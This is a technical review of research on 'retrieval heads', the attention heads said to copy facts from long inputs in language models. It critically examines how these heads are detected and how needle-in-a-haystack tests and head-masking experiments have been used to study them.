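# Retrieval heads: do a few attention heads explain long-context factual recall?

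## What the claim says and how a retrieval head is found

A retrieval head is a small component of a language model that finds information in the model's input and copies it into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, after finding such heads in every model they tested that could handle long documents. They argued that these few heads largely determine whether a model answers from the document or makes something up. They presented a revised version as a talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

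### Tokens, heads and needles

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. The context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. Most current models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to them. Each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, and attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from one token to another. Llama-2-7B, one of the models in the study, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in all.

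*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) splits the work of a head into two parts. The query-key part determines where the head reads. It compares the current token with the tokens before it and gives each of them a weight, and the weights add up to one. The output-value part determines what the head writes, meaning what it extracts from those tokens and adds to the current one. Two heads can therefore read from the same place and write different things. An earlier token j contributes a_j · W_O v_j, where a_j is the weight, v_j is what the head extracts from token j, and W_O is a matrix that turns the extract into the head's output.

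A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Wu and colleagues put the cache for Llama-2-7B at more than 50 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens, compared with less than one for 2,000. If only a few heads need to attend to the entire input, engineers might shrink the cache for all the others, which is one practical reason for the interest in retrieval heads.

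Information moves from one token to another only through attention heads, so some heads must carry a fact from the middle of a long document to the answer. It would be surprising, though, if very few heads did this and the same few did it every time.

The usual way to test long-context recall is the needle-in-a-haystack test, or needle test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides a short sentence (the needle) somewhere in a long irrelevant text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. The standard needle is a twenty-word sentence that recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park, on a sunny day, as the best thing to do in San Francisco.

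### Five properties and one misleading word

Wu and colleagues ascribe five properties to retrieval heads. The heads are universal, appearing in every long-context model in the study, across the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families. They are sparse, making up less than 5% of all heads. They are intrinsic, because they already exist in base models trained on short texts, and the same heads remain in use after further training for longer inputs or chat. They are dynamically activated, with some responding to any needle and others only to certain words or contexts. Finally, they are causal, because the model fails to retrieve the needle when the researchers switch them off, while switching off the same number of random heads does far less damage. The first four properties describe patterns of attention, and only the causal one concerns how the heads affect the answer, so the word "explains"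 in the paper's title depends heavily on it.

"Factuality" in the same title means faithfulness to the input, not truth about the world. The San Francisco needle is an opinion. If a model recommends the Golden Gate Bridge instead, Wu and colleagues count the answer as a hallucination because the input contains no such recommendation, even though the advice is good. If the haystack contained a falsehood and somebody asked about it, well-functioning retrieval heads would retrieve the falsehood.

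### The copying detector

Wu and colleagues find the heads by running needle tests and recording which input token each head weights most heavily at each step of the answer. The method is called the copying detector in this report because it rewards copying.

Each test needs a question q, a needle k that answers it, and a haystack x on some unrelated subject. The researchers check by hand that the model cannot answer from memory. The model then writes its answer greedily, always taking the most probable next token. Call the token it is writing w, and a head's weights over the input a. The head copies w if two conditions hold:

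1. The token w belongs to the needle (w ∈ k).
2. The input position with the highest weight, j = argmax(a), lies inside the needle, and the token at that position is w (x_j = w).

Let g_h be the set of tokens that head h copies in this way. Then

retrieval score of h = |g_h ∩ k| / |k|

or in words, the share of the needle that the head copies. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. (The 2025 version has |g_h| / |k|, which comes to the same thing, because only needle tokens can enter g_h in the first place.) Taken literally, a set would count a repeated word once, and the San Francisco needle repeats "to", "in" and "a". The restatement in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) is clearer on this point: with a needle of n tokens, a head gains 1/n whenever the model writes "Francisco", say, and the head's highest weight falls on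 "Francisco" in the needle.

One test gives little information about a head, so the researchers run about 600 per model. They test three combinations of question, needle and haystack at 20 input lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens. At each length, they place the needle at 10 depths from the start of the text to the end. A head counts as a retrieval head if its average score over all the tests is above 0.1.

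Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, apply a filter from Wu and colleagues that keeps only the tests in which the model's answer recovers more than half of the words of the correct one. The average therefore describes what heads do when retrieval succeeds. The score alone cannot show whether the same heads become inactive when retrieval fails.

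Averaging over many tests also yields a fixed set of heads for each model, the ones with the highest scores. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) applies the same two conditions to a single step of generation, where a head either copies or does not. The heads that copy at a given step form a per-step set, which can change from one word of the answer to the next.

### A worked example

Suppose the needle is "Dana keeps her bike in Oslo", each word is one token, and the model repeats the sentence correctly. Two invented heads behave as follows.

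| Token the model writes | Head A's highest weight is on | Head A copies? | Head B's highest weight is on | Head B copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | the first token of the input | no | bike | no |
| keeps | keeps | yes | bike | no |
| her | her | yes | bike | no |
| bike | bike | yes | bike | yes |
| in | in | yes | bike | no |
| Oslo | Oslo | yes | bike | no |

Head A copies five of the six tokens and scores 0.83, while Head B copies one and scores 0.17. If their average scores stay near these levels, both exceed the 0.1 threshold and count as retrieval heads, even though Head B only attended to one word until the model happened to generate it.

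With a longer needle, a head has to copy more words to qualify. The San Francisco sentence has twenty words, so each copied word adds only about 0.05 to the score, and a head has to average a little over two. That is still a low threshold. It also differs slightly from Wu and colleagues' description of a retrieval head as one that copies in at least 10% of the test cases. A head that copies the whole needle in one test out of ten and nothing in the rest averages 0.1, as does a head that copies a tenth of the needle in every test, even though the two behave very differently.

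The strongest heads clear the bar with plenty of room. In the documentation of the team's code, available through Ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head* (2024), the top head of a Llama-2-7B variant with an 80,000-token window scores 0.94, and the tenth still scores 0.40. The doubtful cases sit further down the ranking, and there the choice of threshold matters a good deal. Later researchers have drawn the line in very different places:

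- *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* counts every head from 0.01 upwards.
- *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) has 0.1 for Llama-3.1 but 0.05 for the Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models.
- *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) keeps the 600 tests and three needles, with haystacks of at most 5,000 tokens, but sets the bar at 0.5.

Others skip the threshold and take a fixed number of the highest-scoring heads. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the top 32 for one comparison, about 3% of the heads in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *DeCoRe* (2024) switches off as many as 100 heads as a precaution, although the scores in every model tested fall below 0.1 just before the 50th head. "The retrieval heads" of a model may well be groups of quite different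 sizes in different papers.

### Older relatives: CopyNet and induction heads

Wu and colleagues credit the idea to two earlier pieces of work. One is CopyNet, which Jiatao Gu and colleagues built in 2016, when most language systems were still recurrent networks that read text one word at a time. They deliberately gave CopyNet what amounts to a single attention head for copying words from the input to the output. If the claim is right, retrieval heads do something similar without anyone having designed them to.

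The other is the induction head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define it by two behaviours on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output makes that token more likely to come next (copying). After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head promotes "sat". In small models, the mechanism takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head records at each position which token came before it, and the induction head attends to positions where that token matches the current one. A former Redwood Research interpretability researcher warns in the LessWrong post *some common confusion about induction heads* that people use the term both for this mechanism, which applies to toy models, and for the behaviour, which researchers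 measure in larger models.

Wu and colleagues deny that they have merely rediscovered induction heads, and they give two reasons. The first is that, by their account, earlier work was confined to models with under one billion parameters, while their own models have 7 to 34 billion. This is not quite fair, since Olsson and colleagues examined heads in a 13-billion-parameter model, although they switched heads off only in small ones. The second reason is that Olsson and colleagues' 2022 paper is about in-context learning, a model's growing ability to predict text as it sees more of it, while the retrieval paper is about answering questions from long documents. But studying different tasks does not show that the heads are different.

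The worked example gives some grounds for suspicion. Head A behaves just as an ideal induction head would. Once the model has written "Dana", an induction head can find "Dana" in the needle, attend to "keeps", and follow the sentence to its end. Only the first word is out of its reach, because nothing in the answer points to the needle yet. So an ideal induction head scores 0.83 here and about 0.95 on a needle of twenty tokens. What a question-driven lookup needs on top of that, finding the right place to start, is worth one token of the score. (In a real haystack a word like "in" occurs all over the place, so matching on one word would often go astray. Olsson and colleagues did observe induction heads that match on several preceding words, which helps.)

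Some overlap between retrieval and induction heads is therefore likely, and Olsson and colleagues treat induction heads as a subset of a larger class of copying heads. Measuring the overlap requires scoring the same heads both ways. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) makes this kind of comparison between induction heads and function-vector heads, which pass on a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. In seven of twelve models, the top 2% of the two kinds had no head in common, yet in most models the top heads of one kind were at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other's score. Retrieval and induction heads could also be distinct sets with correlated scores.

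This later work also weakens the analogy that Wu and colleagues started from. They reasoned that, just as induction heads account for in-context learning, other heads might account for retrieval. But in-context learning no longer seems to depend on one kind of head. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing function-vector heads harmed learning from a few examples more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads did more to reduce how much a longer context improves prediction.

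### Heads the detector cannot see

The copying detector scores a head only while the model is writing its answer. By then, the heads have already moved a great deal of information around while processing the haystack and the question. If a head located the needle during the question, that does not raise its score. According to the code documentation at Ecosyste.ms, the detector works this way because the fast attention routine for long inputs does not return the attention weights, so the program processes the input with that routine and switches to ordinary attention for the answer. Zhang and colleagues instead score heads by how much attention goes from the words of the question to the relevant passage.

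The score also counts only the token that a head attends to most at each step. A head gets no credit for a step if it puts 40% of its attention on the right token but 41% on the first token of the input. If the right token gets even slightly more attention than any other, the head gets full credit, even when its attention is spread thinly over thousands of tokens.

The score also doesn't measure the head's output. An induction head must, by definition, make the copied token more likely, but the copying detector only checks that a head was attending to a token when the model produced it. The head may have had no effect on which token the model produced. Ruling this out requires experiments that remove the head, or a detector that measures its output.

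Finally, the word in the answer has to be the same as the word in the needle. Gema and colleagues give the example of a question whose answer is "Yuki" when the relevant phrase in the input is "Eiffel Tower". A head that reads the phrase and helps produce the name fails the second condition. Wu and colleagues maintain that retrieval heads do more than copy, since these heads are also active in paraphrase and reasoning. The introduction to the first version of their paper describes a "conditional copy-paste algorithm", and the second version changes this to a "copy-paste or paraphrase algorithm", but the detector is the same in both. It can find a head that both copies and paraphrases, but it gives a score of zero to a head that only paraphrases.

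## What attention measurements show: how few heads, how stable, how widely shared

Researchers can check four of the five properties, all except the causal one, by recording where heads attend. Wu and colleagues did this in eleven models from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families. Several are variants of others in the set, with further training for longer inputs or for chat.

### How few heads copy

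In these models, 45% to 73% of heads never copied a needle token in any test, and another 25% to 52% copied now and then but scored below 0.1. That leaves 3% to 6% above the threshold, and only 0.1% to 0.8% above 0.5. In a model with 1,024 heads, this means roughly 30 to 60 retrieval heads, of which at most eight or so copy more than half of the needle on average. (The "less than 5%" in the paper's abstract is slightly too low for some of the models.)

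Few heads copy often, but between 27% and 55% of all heads copied something at least once. The detection is fairly repeatable. Wu and colleagues got the same result on Mistral-7B with 100 needles as with 10.

Later counts are of the same order. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, counted heads in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Model | All heads | Retrieval heads | Share |
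|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,024 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 47 | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 59 | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1,024 | 87 | 8.5% |

Bayram keeps the threshold of 0.1 but uses a simpler detector. It checks only the position where the answer begins, and it credits a head if the head's highest attention weight falls in the needle, whether or not the model then writes that token. This condition is easier to meet, so somewhat higher shares are unsurprising.

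Keeping the cache only for retrieval heads would save less memory than these percentages suggest, because heads share keys and values in groups, and a developer has to keep or discard the cache for a whole group. Each group has seven heads in Qwen2.5-7B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. In a separate run, Bayram found Qwen's 58 retrieval heads spread over 27 of its 112 groups, and Llama's 51 over 35 of its 256. Keeping the retrieval heads, which are 7% of Qwen's heads and 5% of Llama's, therefore requires keeping 24% of Qwen's cache and 14% of Llama's.

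### What "universal" can mean

Retrieval heads are "universal" only in the sense that every model in these studies has some heads that qualify. Wu and colleagues also compared retrieval scores head by head between models. For models from different families, the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.04, which they attribute to different pretraining.

But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping heads 3 and 19, along with their weights, would not change the model's behavior. Training starts from random weights, so there is no reason for head 19 in some layer of Llama to have the same function as head 19 in the same layer of Mistral. Two model families could have the same kind of retrieval heads and still show a correlation of about zero, so the figure is weak evidence about whether their mechanisms are alike.

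### Detectors agree on how many, not on which

Bayram compared his detector with a stricter one, which measures attention from the words of the answer back to the needle. He reports the overlap between the two detectors' lists of heads as a Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten heads with five in common have an index of 5/15, or 0.33, even though they share half their heads.

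The overlap was 0.47 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.22 for Qwen2.5-7B. For lists of equal length, this means the two lists share about 64% of their heads for OLMo and about 36% for Qwen. In a later comparison on Qwen, the overlap was just 0.14. The first comparison used only 30 short inputs per model, so its figures are rough. Still, measurement noise is unlikely to explain gaps this large, because the overlap was 0.95 when Bayram ran the same detector on OLMo at two levels of numerical precision.

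Gema and colleagues found that the copying detector picks out some heads in the early and middle layers of Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. When they measured what heads write instead, the heads that push the model towards the right answer were more concentrated in late layers.

Two papers about "the retrieval heads" of the same model may therefore describe mostly different heads. A result for heads found with one detector may not hold for heads found with another, and several of the studies below use their own detectors.

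### Which heads copy at each step

"Dynamic" has two meanings in this literature. Wu and colleagues mean that some heads respond to any needle and others only to certain content. To separate the two kinds, they count how often a head copies at least one token of the needle. By this count, 12 heads in Llama-2-7B-80K and 36 in Yi-6B-200K were active in every test. This requirement is weak, because Head B in the earlier example, which attends to "bike" until the model happens to write it, would count as active every time.

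*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* looks at single steps of generation instead. The needle in this study is a long random identifier, so the model cannot have seen it in training. At a typical step, about 13 heads in Llama-3.1-8B copy the token being generated. Over the whole run, 238 different heads, or 23% of the total, do so at least once. The overlap between each per-step set and a fixed set of the 20 highest-scoring heads had an average Jaccard index of 0.35, which fell to 0.12 when the researchers enlarged the fixed set to 100. They conclude that the active heads are not just rotating within a slightly larger fixed pool.

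The fall in the index does not support that conclusion. When 13 heads are active and the fixed set has 100 members, the index cannot exceed 13/100, or 0.13, even if every active head is in the fixed set. The measured 0.12 is very close to this ceiling. The same arithmetic works for the other models in the study (the last two columns are approximate, because they treat the averages as if they described one typical step):

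| Model | Heads copying per step | Different heads over the run | Of those copying, in the top 20 | Of those copying, in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 8.6 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 7.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 12.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

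A fixed set of 20 heads thus misses roughly a third of the copying at each step, while a fixed set of 100 misses very little, except in Qwen3-8B, where it misses about a tenth. This also makes the figure of 238 heads less surprising. Most of them must copy only rarely, and Wu and colleagues' scores already included many heads that copied only occasionally.

The active heads change quickly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap between the sets at neighbouring steps is 0.28, so only five or six of the 13 heads stay active from one token to the next. A fixed set shows which heads the model draws on overall, but not which of them are copying at a given token.

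The same researchers trained a small network that takes the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers used to choose the next token, and predicts which heads copy at that step. Its F1 scores, which combine missed heads and false alarms (1 is perfect), were 0.80 to 0.86. The hidden state also correlates strongly with copying one or two steps later, and they take this as a sign of internal planning. The first result is not very surprising, because the heads have already added their output to the hidden state by the time the network receives it. The second may not show planning, because the needle always has the same form and knowing how much of the answer has been written could be enough to predict what comes next.

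### Do the heads survive further training?

Comparing same-numbered heads makes sense when one model started from the weights of another. For such pairs, Wu and colleagues found correlations of 0.84 between Llama-2-7B and its long-context version, 0.87 between Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model whose developers presumably built it from an earlier Mistral-7B. This is the main evidence that the heads are intrinsic, or already present after ordinary pretraining.

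The set of top retrieval heads also stayed mostly stable in a much larger training run. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked Hunyuan-A13B, an 80-billion-parameter Tencent model, as they trained it on another 200 billion tokens to extend its context window from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. They used the copying detector with the usual threshold. Of the top 30 heads, 24 stayed in the top 30 over the first 20 billion tokens, and 28 or 29 did so between each of the later checkpoints. Because these figures compare neighbouring checkpoints, the losses could add up to as many as 13 of the original 30 by the end. Scores rose and more heads crossed the threshold, which suggests that the training mostly strengthened what was already there.

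Liang and colleagues also propose using retrieval scores to monitor training with little compute, because the scores correlated with results on long-context benchmarks. But they measured this correlation on only six checkpoints of a model that was improving throughout, so almost anything else that rose during training would have correlated too.

Adding vision to a model also preserves most of its top heads. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) score each head by the attention from the question to the evidence, minus the attention to the evidence when the question is "N/A", and take the top 5%. Of the 58 top heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images, 46 were already top heads in the text-only Qwen3-8B, compared with about three expected by chance. Instruction tuning preserved 34 of the 39 top heads in Gemma3-12B.

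In a finished model, the top heads for short and long inputs overlap only partly. For text needles, Li and colleagues found that 71% of the top heads at 8,000 tokens were still top heads at 128,000, averaged over six models. By this measure, a list of heads made with short tests will miss a fair number of those that matter most at full length.

The fine-tuning data also matters. Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, extended the context windows of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens by fine-tuning only their attention heads on either real examples or various kinds of synthetic ones. On questions answerable from one paragraph among many, Llama-3 reached an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of 0.83 after training on real data, but no more than 0.49 after training on synthetic data. On questions that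 required combining three facts, the gap was much smaller, 0.45 against 0.41.

Retrieval heads help explain these differences. The synthetic data that worked badly tended to produce fewer of them, and models whose head scores resembled those of the model trained on real data generally performed better. Yet some synthetic data trained largely the right heads and still gave worse results. Zhao and colleagues conclude that having the right heads seems to be necessary but is not sufficient. The evidence that the heads are not sufficient is stronger, because a model that has them and still does badly is enough to show it, while a correlation between heads and performance can't establish that they are necessary.

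### A puzzle in the OLMo-2 checkpoints

To see when the heads appear, Bayram ran his detector on 45 versions of OLMo-2 saved during training, from 84 billion to 3,859 billion tokens. The count stays at around 100 heads for the first 2,000 billion tokens, then jumps to between 300 and 449, about three and a half times as many. Bayram describes this as an abrupt, phase-transition-like onset.

In his other runs, however, the finished model has only 81 to 95 retrieval heads, fewer than the first checkpoint. He does not explain the discrepancy. He may have run the checkpoint series with different settings. He says that he repeated the full procedure at each checkpoint, but his overview of the settings for each head count omits this series. Small changes in set-up seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, since different input lengths changed OLMo's count by only a dozen or so in his other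 runs.

The other possibility is that the jump is real and later training undid it. All 45 checkpoints come from the first stage of pretraining, so later training would have had to push more than 200 heads back below the threshold. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that retrieval heads persist once formed. Running the detector on the last checkpoint with the settings used for the finished model would settle the question.

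Oddly, the count also drops to 112 at one checkpoint, about three quarters of the way through the series, and then recovers. Perhaps many heads score close to the threshold, so a small shift moves hundreds of them across it. About 100 retrieval heads are already present at the earliest checkpoint, so the series does not show the count rising from zero.

### Spoken and visual needles

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, tested whether the same heads retrieve a number when it is spoken and when it is displayed, using eight models that take in sound and video. They hid a six-digit number in a long video, either as synthesised speech or as a banner on the screen for one second, and kept everything else the same. They used the detector from Li and colleagues. Between 69% and 83% of the top 5% of heads were the same for the spoken and the displayed number,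 and the correlation across all heads was 0.88 to 0.92.

The correlations with the spoken digits were lower for natural-image needles. Wang and colleagues infer that the choice of heads depends more on the content being retrieved than on whether it is presented as sound or image. Li and colleagues' results also suggest this, since text rendered as an image mostly engaged the heads used for ordinary text. However, the comparison with natural images is less controlled than the one between speech and banner, because the images came from a different benchmark with different questions and surroundings.

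Both studies measure attention from the question to the evidence. They make a good case that models reuse the heads that locate evidence, but not that those heads also copy the answer.

### What attention leaves open

None of these measurements can establish that the heads produce the answer. In the "Yuki" example from Gema and colleagues, one head puts 30% of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but contributes almost nothing towards "Yuki", while another puts only 8% there and contributes strongly towards "Yuki", so a detector based on attention picks the wrong head. Even Gema and colleagues' own score, which takes the output into account, does not reliably identify the heads that matter individually. Its top ten in Qwen3-8B shared only two heads with the top ten from activation patching, which tests heads by intervening on them.

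Failures are also hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues find that when a model makes up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attend to the first tokens of the input, where attention often has little effect. This might be the cause of the error or a symptom of an earlier one. For example, the best-known retrieval head in Llama-2-7B is in layer 16, and where it attends depends on the output of earlier layers. If that output lacked the information needed to find the right tokens, the retrieval had gone wrong before layer 16.

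Attention weights also can't show how many of the heads a model needs. When 13 heads all attend to the same word at the same step, the answer may depend on only one of them or on all 13, and the weights could look the same in both cases.

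## What happens in needle tests when the heads are switched off

To test whether a model needs its retrieval heads, researchers mask them, removing their contribution while the model runs, and check whether the model still finds the needle. The causal part of Wu and colleagues' claim depends on such experiments.

### What masking can show

If a model stops finding needles when researchers switch off a group of heads, it needs something in that group, but the group may not be enough on its own. Removing a fuse turns off a lamp, but the fuse doesn't produce the light. To test whether the group is enough, researchers have to keep it and remove or restrict everything else.

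It is hard even to establish which heads are necessary. When two heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both makes the model fail. When heads work in sequence, removing any one of them causes failure, so quite different groups can all prove necessary. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, used two search methods to find the heads that five models use to copy a domain name or IP address from a short record. In each model the two methods agreed on only three to five heads out of 20, yet masking either group impaired copying about equally.

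Researchers must also choose what to replace a head's output with. Bayram sets it to zero. In normal use the output may never be close to zero, so later layers could receive an input unlike any in training, and the model could fail for that reason alone. A gentler method substitutes the head's average output over many inputs, which removes only what is specific to the current input. Kadir and colleagues also swap in the head's output from a second prompt with the same record but a different question. If the right answer becomes less likely, the head was contributing something that depended on the question. The reverse swap tests a kind of sufficiency, namely whether the head's output from the retrieval prompt makes the answer more likely even when the question is about something else.

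The usual control is to switch off the same number of randomly chosen heads, which shows whether the model can cope with losing that many heads of any kind. This control is lenient because roughly half or more of all heads never copy anything, and many of those may do little in a needle test. Heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads make a fairer comparison.

### Masking whole heads

Wu and colleagues masked heads in descending order of retrieval score and tested three models on needles not used to detect the heads. Llama-2-7B-80K's accuracy was 63.6% with the top 20 heads masked and 94.7% with 20 random heads masked. Masking the top 50, about 5% of the heads in a model of this size, brought all three models below 50%.

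This is a large effect, but the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that removing the retrieval heads completely makes retrieval fail. Fifty is about the number of heads above the 0.1 threshold in such a model, and a score below 50% can still include a good deal of successful recall.

The kind of error changes as the researchers mask more heads. Once they mask those with scores above 0.4 (the ten or so strongest in Llama-2-7B-80K), the model starts to give incomplete answers. For example, it recommends Dolores Park on a sunny day but leaves out the sandwich. As they mask more heads, it increasingly makes up answers, such as going to the beach. A third error, reporting something irrelevant from the haystack, also occurs without masking, when the retrieval heads attend to the wrong sentence.

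Incomplete answers are to be expected if different heads copy different words. The made-up answers are still fluent, which suggests that the model has lost access to the needle but not its ability to write.

Masking these heads can cause a model to make up an answer. When unmasked models make something up, attention drifts to the first token, but the masking results don't establish whether this drift is a cause or a symptom.

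Bayram repeated the experiment with a passphrase of five random characters, hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of text. Masking 87 heads in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, but masking 58 in Qwen2.5-7B reduced it from 1.00 to only 0.58. In both models, masking the same number of random heads had no effect.

The OLMo result looks so clean partly because a model that gets four of the five characters right scores zero. The Qwen result is harder to reconcile with the claim, because the model still found more than half of the needles after losing every head the detector picked out. Either Qwen has another way of finding needles or the detector missed some of the heads. The second explanation seems likely, because the heads that Bayram's two detectors picked out in Qwen overlapped so little.

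### Masking part of a head

A more precise experiment removes only some of the numbers a head uses to decide where to read. It relies on rotary position embeddings, which most current open models use to represent the distance between tokens.

Before a head compares the current token's query vector with an earlier token's key vector, the model splits both into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position m and a key at position n, pair i then contributes

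q_i · R((n − m)θ_i) k_i

to the match, where R is a rotation by the angle in brackets and θ_i is the pair's frequency. Only the distance n − m matters, and some pairs rotate much faster than others. With OLMo-2-7B's settings, the fastest pair turns full circle about every six tokens, while the slowest needs about 2.6 million.

A fast pair is little help in finding a needle at an unknown distance, because the same query and key can match at one distance and not match three tokens further on. A slow pair gives nearly the same result wherever the needle is.

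Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, first showed that retrieval heads depend on the dimensions that rotary position embedding rotates most slowly. They tested models on questions with 20 documents, one of which held the answer, rather than on needle tests, and selected heads by how much attention passed between the documents and the question and answer. Masking the slowest 32 of the 128 dimensions in these heads cut accuracy from 54% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 57% to 37% in OLMo-2-7B, and from 59% to under 1% in Qwen2.5-7B. Masking the fastest 32 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points at most.

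The effect of masking Llama's slowest 16 dimensions depended on how far the answer was from the question. Accuracy fell from 60% to 14% when the answer was in the first document, but rose slightly, from 49% to 52%, when it was in the last document, right next to the question.

Bayram then ran the experiment on needle tests and added random dimensions as a control. He zeroed dimensions in OLMo's 30 highest-scoring heads at once, with inputs of 4,096 tokens:

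| Dimensions zeroed per head (of 128) | Accuracy, slowest dimensions | Accuracy, random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Intervening on the rotary dimensions gives better evidence than masking whole heads, because these dimensions affect where a head reads but not how it turns what it reads into output. When recall collapses, it is probably because the heads can no longer find the needle.

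Bayram also checked whether the effect is specific to retrieval heads. Zeroing the slowest 16 dimensions in other heads from the same layers did no harm, and zeroing them in the retrieval heads made OLMo only 0.9% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. But both checks used 16 dimensions, where recall had fallen only to 0.885, so they are weak evidence about the cut of 32, which did much more damage. The effect was less specific in Qwen2.5-7B, where perplexity rose by 10%.

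In the Qwen results, zeroing 16 slow dimensions in 30 heads reduced accuracy more than removing 58 heads altogether (to 0.31 versus 0.58). Part of the gap may come from input length, since the first figure is for 4,096 tokens and the second is an average that includes shorter inputs. A damaged head may also do more harm than a removed one, because it still produces output after reading from the wrong place, and that output may disrupt later layers. If so, the size of the drop does not directly measure how much the model relied on the head.

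### How redundancy hides an effect

When Bayram zeroed 16 dimensions in one OLMo head at a time, accuracy stayed at 1.00 for each of the 30 heads. The effect appears only when he changes many heads together, and in some models 30 are not enough. The next table gives the drop in accuracy after zeroing the slowest 16 dimensions in a growing share of the retrieval heads:

| Model | Heads changed | Share of detected retrieval heads | Drop in accuracy |
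|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30 | 30% | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51 | 50% | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 101 | 100% | 0.975 |
| Mistral-7B | 30 | 31% | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B | 60 | 62% | 0.225 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 100% | 0.69 |

Switching off the 30 strongest heads in Qwen2.5-14B barely lowers recall, but switching off the next 21 as well removes more than half of it. It seems more likely that the remaining heads can do the job until too few are left than that the 30 strongest contribute almost nothing. The test is also easy for these models, which score 1.00 when intact, so they can lose some capacity before their scores drop.

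A poor ranking of the heads could produce the same pattern, and this seems to partly explain the Mistral results. When Bayram zeroed the slow dimensions in half of the retrieval heads that his simpler detector found, accuracy fell by only 0.14, while the same change in the control heads reduced it to zero. When he chose the heads with his stricter detector, accuracy fell to zero for the retrieval heads and stayed at 1.00 for the controls. The simpler detector had evidently left important heads in the control group.

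Finding no effect from masking a few heads is weak evidence that those heads do nothing. Wu and colleagues' result for 20 heads may likewise understate how much Llama depends on its retrieval heads as a group.

### Masking the heads that copy at each step

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* uses masking to argue that the set of retrieval heads active at each step matters more than any fixed set. For each token of the answer, the researchers run Llama-3.1-8B normally, note which heads copy the token it is about to write, and discard that token. They then mask those heads and have the model generate the token again. For comparison, they mask the same number of heads, chosen either from the top of a fixed ranking or at random.

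Masking the per-step set did by far the most damage, and the model failed at nearly every input length and needle position. In a second experiment, with haystacks of 5,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0 as the number of masked per-step heads rose to 20. Other heads began to copy in their place. With five or more masked, an average of 4.5 to 7 heads from the top 20 of the fixed ranking did so at the step where this happened most. This did not restore the correct answer, so the researchers conclude that the per-step heads are irreplaceable.

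The comparison is unfair, however, because the researchers choose the per-step heads after seeing which token those heads copied. By definition, these heads attend most to the right token when it is needed, while some heads in the fixed and random sets will be attending elsewhere at any given step. Removing the per-step heads is therefore bound to do more harm than removing an equal number chosen without knowing the token.

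The per-step procedure also reselects the heads to mask at every token, so it can mask many different heads over the course of an answer, while the fixed control masks the same 13 or so throughout. An average of 13 heads copy at each step in this model, so masking up to 20 will often remove all of them. The model's failure under this masking shows that it needs some of these heads, but not that each one is irreplaceable.

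The scoring exaggerates the effect further because the needle is a long random identifier and a single wrong character counts as failure. If the identifier took 20 tokens and masking gave each token a 10% chance of being wrong, the model would get the whole string right only about 12% of the time (0.9^20).

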